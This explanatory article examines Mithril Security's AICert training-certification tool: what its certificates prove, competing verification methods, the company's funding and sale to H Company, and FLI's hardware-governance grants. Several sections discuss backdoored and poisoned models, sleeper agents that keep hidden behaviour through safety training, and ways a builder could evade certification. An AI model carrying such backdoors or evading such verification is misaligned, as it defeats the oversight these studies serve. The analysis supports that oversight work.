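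The overview also says that the boot updates PCRs 0 to 13, which include PCR 8. If the boot records something in PCR 8, the final value depends on both that entry and the weights, and a verifier needs the earlier value to reproduce it. The repository's sample list of expected measurements does not include PCR 8. There is no problem if the boot leaves the register empty, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether it does.

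Another sentence in the guide seems to swap two hash functions. It tells users to expect SHA-256 hashes for versions on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and SHA-1 hashes for other input files. Code repositories normally identify versions with SHA-1, as the TinyLlama example does. The difference matters to anyone verifying the data because SHA-1 is weaker. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

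Other pages' descriptions of AICert never matched the release. The product page, also called *AICert*, describes builders supplying their own training code as a packaged application, and the documentation's front page advertises "flexible training" with the builder's preferred tools. But version 1.0 accepts only a configuration for the copy of Axolotl in the image. The front page also lists GPU support as "coming soon", although Aguirre and Millet gave it as the reason for creating AICert, and the repository's example runs on a GPU.

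## What an AICert certificate proves

On its product page for AICert, Mithril Security calls a certificate "irrefutable proof" of a model's origin and lists uses such as proving that a model was not trained on copyrighted or biased data. In its technical overview, however, the company writes that AICert can certify only that a particular piece of code ran on some data. Users have to check the content of the code and data for themselves.

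How much a certificate proves varies a good deal from claim to claim, even if it passes every check, including those AICert leaves to the user, and Azure's vTPM reports accurately.

### Which data went into the model

A verifier who has copies of the files can use the certificate to prove which ones went into the fine-tuning run. The certificate is also good evidence that no other files did, because Axolotl trained offline.

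A verifier without the files learns only that some data with that hash existed. Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the check requires access to the data. Access is usually easy because AICert accepts only public data, but the owner of a dataset can delete it later. The certificate would still be valid, but nobody without a copy of the files could find out what they contained.

The certificate also identifies the exact base model, but it contains no evidence about that model's training, which makes up nearly all of the finished model's training. In the TinyLlama example, the "3T" in the base model's name refers to 3 trillion training tokens. The Alpaca run added roughly 200,000, so the certificate covers about one training token in 15 million.

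A dishonest builder could secretly train a model on forbidden data, upload it to Hugging Face as a base model, and then give it a short certified run on harmless examples. Every check would succeed, and the certificate would correctly identify the uploaded model as the starting point. A verifier would have to ask where that model came from to catch the builder.

In principle, the base model could have its own certificate, and so could the model it was built from. But AICert 1.0 cannot certify training from scratch, so every chain of certified models starts from a model whose history nobody has verified.

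### Copyrighted, personal and biased data

For a model based on TinyLlama, an AICert certificate contains no information about the first 3 trillion tokens of training data. It therefore cannot support Millet's claim that AICert lets providers prove their model was not trained on copyrighted data, biased data or personal data used without consent. The claim can hold only for the fine-tuning files, and only after someone has inspected them.

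Inspection is practical for small datasets. One person could read all 2,000 Alpaca examples and look for names and addresses. With 2 million examples, the verifier would have to rely on software, which would miss some names and addresses.

Copyright is harder to check because a text often contains no sign of who owns it. Openly licensed text is usually under copyright too, so most builders need to show that they have permission, but AICert does not record licences. Its restriction to public data does not establish permission either, since people can upload material to Hugging Face without the rights to it.

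A hash cannot show whether data is biased, because bias depends on what one measures. In Laminator, a system built by Duddu and colleagues, a program inside an enclave calculates a statistic, such as the ratio of men to women in a dataset, and the enclave signs the result together with the dataset's hash. The verifier gets a reliable figure without seeing the data, though someone still has to decide which ratios are acceptable. AICert makes no measurements of this kind.

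The product page also promises proof that a builder used safety procedures during training. This claim is better supported because it concerns something present in the run. If a builder fine-tunes a model on public examples of how to refuse dangerous requests, the certificate proves that those examples were among the inputs, but not that they had the desired effect. Anthropic's sleeper agent models, for example, kept their hidden behaviour through safety training.

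### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase in a prompt. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". But near the end of the same article, they say that the project "has yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets used". If AICert cannot detect a poisoned dataset, its certificate cannot rule out a backdoor that came from one.

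AICert can expose a builder who edits the weights after the run, as Mithril Security did with PoisonGPT, and it prevents a builder from adding an unrecorded file. It does not protect against a backdoor in the declared data or the base model. Mithril Security warns in the project's repository that AICert does not audit code or data for such threats, and leaves the inspection to users and "the AI community".

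That inspection can be very difficult. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the dataset. In a larger dataset, those examples are therefore a smaller share and harder to find.

The certificate would be more useful after someone discovered a backdoor. Investigators would know which files and which base model to search, and the builder could not substitute clean files for the ones in the record.

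### How much computation the run used

AICert's compute figure comes from the training software, and it can differ enough from the upper bound based on chip speed to change whether a rule applies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a builder fine-tunes TinyLlama with one pass over 100 million tokens, and the run takes 90 minutes on one A100.

| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
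| Estimate from model size and data | 6 × (1.1 × 10^9) × 10^8 | 6.6 × 10^17 |
| Upper bound from chip speed and time | (3.12 × 10^14) × 5,400 seconds | 1.7 × 10^18 |

The upper bound is about two and a half times the estimate. If a rule required approval for runs above 10^18 operations, this run would be exempt under the estimate but not under the upper bound. A regulator who accepts the estimate has to trust the training software, which the vTPM has measured, whereas the upper bound requires only the chip's specifications and an honest record of the time.

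The difference of about 10^18 operations could be idle time or undeclared work. Idle time is more likely here, because the measured system image contains only the software that AICert needs. On a machine without attestation, a verifier could not distinguish between the two.

Neither figure includes the base model. By the same formula, training TinyLlama from scratch took about 2 × 10^22 operations, 30,000 times as many as this run. The certificate therefore leaves out nearly all of the computation that matters for rules about a model's total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk at around 10^25 operations. A single A100 working at full speed would take about 1,000 years to reach that threshold.

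### Runs without a certificate

The company that trains a model decides which runs to certify. It could train ten models, certify the most harmless and offer a different one over the internet, where customers cannot hash the weights to check which model they are using. It could also repeat a certified run 20 times and publish only the model that scored best. The published certificate would be accurate, but the company would have used 20 times as much computation as it reported.

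A regulator has to start from the chips to find missing runs. If a company owns 1,000 GPUs and its certificates account for 700 of them over a year, it has to explain how it used the other 300. Baker and colleagues treat this compute accounting as a separate check from re-running parts of a declared workload. The two checks reinforce each other, because a company that has to account for all its chips has little computing power left for fabricating a training history.

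In another approach, chips would occasionally save a hash or a copy of the weights in their memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could then check whether the declared training history leads to those weights. A saved copy that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. AICert could supply records of the declared runs, but it cannot detect undeclared ones.

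### Limits that the developers disclosed

Aguirre and Millet acknowledge most of AICert's practical limits. It certifies only fine-tuning, works only with data publicly available online, and requires an Azure account and Azure GPUs. No third party had audited it, and its robustness was untested. Mithril Security also warns in the documentation against using AICert in production.

The most serious of these limits for anyone relying on a certificate is that AICert has not been audited, because the proof depends on its software recording the right files at the right time. Trail of Bits found serious flaws of a similar kind in WhatsApp's attested system, which Meta built with far greater resources.

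Mithril Security planned to support Amazon's and Google's clouds. It also planned to link certificates to benchmark results, which would have let a builder prove how the finished model performed as well as what went into it. Aguirre and Millet also announced support for Azure's confidential GPUs. But by May 2025, Mithril Security's public repository had received no new code since the release.

### Other ways to verify training

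Signing a model is the easiest alternative, but a signature identifies only the publisher and the exact file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends a standard for labelling media files so that it can also reveal tampering with datasets and models. Like AICert, this approach does not show whether the original data was good.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, proposed a method that needs no special hardware. The developer gives the verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then uses the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it:

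memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the declared text

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.2 on unseen text and 3.0 on the declared text, memorisation is the difference, 0.2. Memorisation should peak in the copy of the model saved just after it trained on that text. The developer also has to derive the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so changing one item reorders everything, which makes a false history harder to construct.

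Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It worked well when a developer had left out declared data, but much less well when a developer had added undeclared data, because a verifier cannot test for text they don't know about. When the researchers added 50% more data from the same source to one stretch of training, the memorisation test showed no difference, but an unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition. Both tests could miss smaller additions, and Choi and colleagues said their method could not yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. AICert is stronger here because it records even a small extra file.

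In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had an auditor repeat the whole training run. To remove rounding differences between GPUs, both sides calculate with extra digits and then round. When a result falls close to a rounding boundary, the developer records which way it rounded the result, and the auditor does the same. The researchers obtained identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model and for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

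Because the match must be exact, even one added example would show up. If the two sides disagree, they compare hashes of saved copies, halving the range each time, until they find where the runs diverged. With 1,000 copies, that takes about ten comparisons. The drawbacks are that the auditor sees everything and needs enough computing power to repeat the training.

Newer methods repeat only parts of a run. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to hashes of the saved copies before a random draw determines which segments a verifier will re-run. If a developer hid data in one of 100 segments and the verifier re-ran ten, the verifier would have a 10% chance of selecting the altered one.

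Liu and Sharma's system records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update and replays about 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with up to 2 billion parameters, and the tests included training from scratch, which AICert does not support. When the amount of added data was what known poisoning attacks require, the system detected it almost every time, while Choi and colleagues' method often missed it.

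Liu and Sharma spread the added data evenly over the run, which makes it easier for the verifier to detect. At a 1% replay rate, an attacker who altered 300 updates would have about a 5% chance of avoiding replay, but one who altered a single update would have a 99% chance. The system also depends on an obfuscated program on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption because the developer controls the machine.

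Attested hardware has also improved. Laminator, from 2024, ran entirely on a CPU inside SGX. Attestation added at most 0.32% to the training time, but a text classifier with only 2 million parameters took about 59 hours to train. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) moved the approach to an Intel TDX processor and an Nvidia H100. It can certify both training from scratch and fine-tuning. For datasets too large for protected memory, it hashes each record as the training program reads it, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the records.

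Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust hardware, but proving every training step is still slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a system that needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a run of 250 steps would take about 17 hours to prove. They argue that a different design, in which independent devices record the traffic between machines, could cover the largest training runs at an added cost of roughly 2–10%. As of June 2026, that design was a blueprint, and they expected a working prototype to take about three years.

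*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier proof, in which a developer proves a model's test score without revealing its weights. The developer commits to the finished model before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. But the proof doesn't show which data produced the model, so it complements a training record and cannot replace one.

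The methods also differ in cost and in what a verifier has to take on trust:

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AICert | Azure and AICert's software | No slowdown, according to Mithril Security, but no published timings |
| Model signing | The publisher's key | One signature per release |
| Choi and colleagues | Full access to data and weights; statistical tests | About 1.3% of the training computation for the new tests |
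| Srivastava and colleagues | At least one honest auditor | 1.2–1.4 times the training time for the developer, 1.3–1.7 times for the auditor |
| Liu and Sharma | An obfuscated program on the developer's machine | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Intel, Nvidia and the absence of physical attacks | Less than 11% for common operations |
| Liang and colleagues | Cryptography | 41–59 seconds per proof for models of 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, covering the main operations only |

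The system of Chantasantitam and colleagues is the closest successor to AICert for a company that wants to certify fine-tuning on its own data. It accepts private datasets, attests the GPU and does not require trust in the cloud provider's administrators. The verifier must still decide whether the data was lawful and had not been poisoned, and a verifier who cannot see a private dataset has to rely on someone else's inspection.

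## Funding, the turn to web agents and the sale to H Company

Mithril Security planned to extend AICert to private datasets itself. By May 2025 it had published no code for this, and H Company, a Paris startup that makes AI agents, had bought Mithril.

### Investors and grants

In May 2023 Mithril Security announced a pre-seed round, a small investment that startups often take before they have much revenue. Three funds led the round, according to Help Net Security's *Mithril Security raises €1.2 million to protect data privacy in AI*. They were CyberImpact, a French cybersecurity fund; Polytechnique Venture, a French fund that backs deep-tech startups; and ITFarm, a Japanese investor that works from Silicon Valley. An incubator at the University of California, Berkeley, had also invested when the company joined its programme.

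Nordic 9's *Mithril Security raises €1.2M in a pre-seed round backed by Auriga Partners* (2023), a deal listing dated 26 May, gives the sum as $1.31 million. It lists Auriga Partners instead of CyberImpact. The other three investors match, so the two names probably refer to the same backer, perhaps a fund and its management firm.

These investors backed Mithril Security as a privacy company. The announcement was about BlindBox, and Millet said the company wanted to do for data analysed by outside systems what HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, had done for websites. Huynh had moved to California a few months earlier to help find customers in North America. Mithril Security created the repositories for AICert and AIGovTool in July, less than ten weeks after the announcement.

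The €1.2 million would have paid the 18 people the company had in early 2022 for about 13 months, assuming each cost €60,000 a year. Millet told Help Net Security that the company was preparing a second round for the end of 2023, but it does not appear to have announced one.

OpenAI helped to fund BlindLlama-v2 through its Cybersecurity Grant Program. Mithril Security advertised the grant on its home page but gave no amount.

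### What the Future of Life Institute contributed

FLI spent $16.3 million in 2023, about twelve times what Mithril Security had raised. Most of that money came from an endowment that began with a donation by the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021.

Mithril Security is not on the Future of Life Institute's published lists of grants. The institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists 16 recipients, with amounts from $22,000 for the Center for AI Safety to $1,858,000 for FAR AI, which held the 2026 workshop on verifying AI development. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) and *2024 Grants* show the same six highlights. Its *2025 Grants* has eight entries.

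A grant list is probably the wrong place to look, because FLI's accounts describe its grants as going to charitable organisations and Mithril Security was a business. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* have two other categories that could include a payment to a software company:

| FLI's spending | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | $9,199,231 | $7,262,618 |
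| Contracts and awards | $657,760 | $1,185,295 |
| Legal and professional fees for programmes | $1,604,780 | $1,730,385 |
| Total, including all other spending | $16,317,712 | $17,399,051 |

If FLI paid for the prototypes under "contracts and awards", it spent at most $1.84 million on them over the two years. The real figure would be much lower, since that category also covers every other contract and probably prizes such as the $70,000 that FLI awarded in a 2024 contest for creative works about superintelligence. But FLI could also have recorded a payment as a professional fee, and it names no suppliers in either category. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises the institute's tax filings, lists the pay of its senior staff but no contractors. None of these documents gives an amount for Mithril Security.

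The two organisations also described their relationship in different ways. On its home page, Mithril Security put Aguirre's testimonial under the heading "What our clients say" and linked to a "customer story". Aguirre and Millet called AICert a collaboration. In the company's blog posts, Mithril Security wrote of a "technical collaboration" and Millet of a partnership. These descriptions are compatible, since an organisation can pay for a collaboration.

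The word "clients" is weak evidence of payment, though. Under the same heading, the head of an unnamed healthcare startup says only that Mithril Security "appears to offer a solution" to a privacy problem, which sounds more like something a prospective customer would say. It would still be surprising if a startup with so little money had built two prototypes for a wealthy nonprofit without being paid.

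If FLI commissioned the prototypes, its announcements described work it had paid for and should carry less weight. FLI also wanted hardware governance to look feasible, so its praise is not independent evidence even if it paid nothing.

### LaVague

Mithril Security's next product, LaVague, had little to do with governance. It is an open-source framework for building web agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out written instructions on websites. An engineer testing an online shop might tell an agent to put a pair of shoes in the basket and check the total, and the agent would find the right buttons and click them. In a conventional test, the engineer writes code for each click and often has to rewrite it when the page changes.

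In an undated job advert titled *IT manager*, Mithril Security called LaVague "our primary business focus". It was aiming the product at website testers and web automation specialists. It was about to launch a managed platform, which would let customers use LaVague without running it themselves, and planned to grow to 50 employees within 12 months. The advert still mentioned secure enclaves as the company's other line of work.

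The change probably came in 2024, though the exact timing is unclear. Millet did not mention LaVague in the July 2024 update on the company's projects, but that update covered only its security products.

The company's only stated reason was that LaVague was "rapidly gaining traction". Mithril's older products had also become harder to sell. Once Microsoft made GPUs with confidential computing generally available in September 2024, customers could rent stronger protection than BlindLlama's directly from the cloud provider, although they still needed software to use it.

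Demand for the governance tools was weaker still. No law required a company to lease a model through a metered enclave or to certify its fine-tuning, so the main customers would have been developers who chose to do so. Few programmers took an interest either. On GitHub, where users can bookmark a project by starring it, AIGovTool had seven stars in April 2025, 16 months after its release, and AICert had 15 in May 2025.

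### The sale

Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025) puts H Company's first funding round at $220 million, nearly 170 times the size of Mithril Security's. Fortune (2024) lists the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the company's backers. But Charles Kantor, then H Company's chief executive, told Fortune in November 2024 that it had less money than its competitors and would have to raise more.

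Sources disagree about when H bought Mithril Security. French Tech Journal relayed the news from Sifted in spring 2025, and Dealroom, a startup database, dates the acquisition to May 2025. But in June, Sifted wrote that H had "quietly acquired" the company the year before.

The earlier date is more likely. Sifted had interviewed Kantor for the article, while a database may record when a deal became public. French Tech Journal also reports that H released Runner H, its first agent, after the acquisition, and that release came in November 2024. Lauverjat was still answering questions about SGX for Mithril Security after a flaw came to light in late August. If this is right, the sale happened in the autumn of 2024, within months of AICert's release. Neither publication gives a price.

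They also differ on why H wanted the company. According to French Tech Journal, H hoped to strengthen its work on autonomous agents, which would make LaVague the reason for the purchase. But Kantor told Sifted that H had bought Mithril Security for its security work and for people with security skills. Kantor said the web-automation product "was not our angle" and added, "Today that technology is not used in our products."

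Kantor had just been talking about web automation, so "that technology" almost certainly means LaVague rather than secure enclaves. Kantor did not say whether H used Mithril Security's privacy tools, AIGovTool or AICert.

Kantor's account is first-hand, but the two businesses clearly overlapped. The same article announced Tester H, an agent that lets engineers describe website tests in ordinary language, which is close to what LaVague offered. H could have used the team's experience with web agents without using its code, so both explanations may be partly true. H also had a particular need for experienced staff because three of its founders had left three months after the $220 million round.

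The plan to build a company of 50 people around LaVague evidently ended with the sale. H had only 70 employees in June 2025.

### The roadmap and the code

In July 2024, Millet set out company plans that included a substantial role for both prototypes. The table compares those plans with the newest code in each tool's public repository.

| Planned feature | Tool | Target | Newest public code |
|---|---|---|---|
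| GPU support | AIGovTool | End of 2024 | 30 November 2023 |
| Shared ownership of a model | AIGovTool | 2025 | 30 November 2023 |
| A switch that slows a model down | AIGovTool | 2025 | 30 November 2023 |
| Confidential fine-tuning | AICert | July 2025 | 25 June 2024 |

All of that code is older than the roadmap, so it cannot include any of the four features. The dates come from the last recorded checks of the repositories, on 1 April 2025 for AIGovTool and 12 May 2025 for AICert. By then, only the deadline for GPU support had passed. There is no sign of a later release.

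The company might have done some of the work privately. Millet invited customers to ask for early access to the improved AIGovTool and promised news that summer about "some ongoing new contracts". Any private version would have gone to H with the rest of the company, and no outsider could check it.

The features would have taken very different amounts of work. The slow-down switch would only require the enclave to wait before answering. A model that takes 0.1 seconds per query can answer 36,000 queries an hour one after another. With a 10-second wait before each, it could answer about 356. A custodian could then restrict a borrower it had begun to distrust without cutting off a hospital or a government completely.

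To support GPUs, by contrast, Mithril Security would have had to rebuild AIGovTool on processors and GPUs with confidential computing, and then show that the custodian's server could check both.

AICert's dependence on public data was its most restrictive limit for companies, and confidential fine-tuning would have addressed it. Aguirre and Millet also planned support for Azure's confidential GPUs. Microsoft made those GPUs generally available three months after Mithril Security last changed AICert's code, around the time Mithril was probably being sold. By 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues had built a system with both features.

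Mithril Security stopped changing each tool's public code at about the time it announced the tool. It last changed AIGovTool on the day of the announcement (Mithril Security, 2023) and AICert four weeks before FLI published the joint article. AIGovTool's public code had not changed for nearly eight months when Millet wrote the roadmap.

### Later use of the prototypes

Both tools have the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may still copy, modify and sell them, but few people seem to have tried. Developers who want to build on a GitHub project usually make a linked copy called a "fork". When last checked, AIGovTool had no forks and AICert had two. Someone could have downloaded the code without forking it, but no later system is known to use either tool.

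AICert has had some influence as a point of comparison. Vandendriessche and colleagues discussed it when they presented AIBoMGen in 2026, but they built their own platform. PoisonGPT may be remembered longer than either tool because MITRE lists it in its catalogue of attacks.

The Future of Life Institute does not appear to have treated the prototypes as major achievements. It mentions neither AIGovTool nor AICert in its annual reports for 2023 and 2024, though it includes a different hardware project among its grant highlights for 2024.

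### FLI's next hardware project

When the Future of Life Institute (2023) announced AIGovTool, it hoped that such demonstrations would encourage chipmakers and policymakers to put better security into future hardware. A year later it was paying for research towards that goal.

The research concerned flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding these mechanisms to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. The hardware is meant to produce evidence that its owner is keeping to an agreement, and to enforce some of the terms automatically, without the parties having to reveal their private data to one another.

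In the second half of 2024, three funders set aside $4.1 million for flexHEG research, as described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, provided $2.7 million, FLI $1 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million. The recommended grants were:

| Recipient | From FLI | From Tallinn and Borgeson |
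|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | $493,000 | $19,000 |
| Oregon State University | $254,000 | $17,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $209,000 | $24,000 |
| Mila, a Quebec AI institute | $23,000 | $6,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $21,000 | $1,000 |
| Amodo Design | $0 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, for two projects | $0 | $1,342,000 |
| TamperSec | $0 | $461,000 |

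These are recommendations, and the fund warned that some grants might fall through. Mithril Security is not among the recipients. The fund did not publish a list of applicants, so it is unclear whether the company applied. Mithril was probably already focused on LaVague, and may already have belonged to H Company.

All of FLI's money was to go to universities and nonprofits, while the other two funders were to support the three companies. This fits the pattern in FLI's accounts and makes it less surprising that Mithril Security, also a company, is missing from its grant lists.

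FLI also had a say in how the other funders spent their money. Richard Mallah, its principal AI safety strategist, was one of four advisers for the whole round. Each adviser estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. The funders decided how far to rely on each adviser and could adjust the final amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the process generally favours projects that at least one adviser is keen to fund, even if the others are less enthusiastic.

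Unlike AIGovTool, which gives a single custodian the off-switch, flexHEGs are meant to be controlled multilaterally, so that several parties can rely on the same guarantees. Their drawback is that they require new hardware, whereas Mithril Security built its prototypes for machines that anyone could already rent.

FLI wrote in 2023 that the security of measures like those in the prototypes needed testing and improvement for some uses, but it has not publicly linked its flexHEG funding to its work with Mithril Security. It is therefore unclear whether the prototypes convinced FLI that existing hardware was not good enough. Tallinn's larger contribution suggests that interest in new hardware went well beyond the collaboration.

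Research on existing hardware has also continued. Petrie first designed an off-switch that uses firmware and chips' existing security features, as the fastest way to get a hardware-backed switch into use, and later proposed one built into the chip. Petrie's paper on the built-in version also raises the possibility of requiring several parties to approve a chip's use cryptographically. Mithril Security had planned something similar for individual models when it promised shared ownership in AIGovTool.
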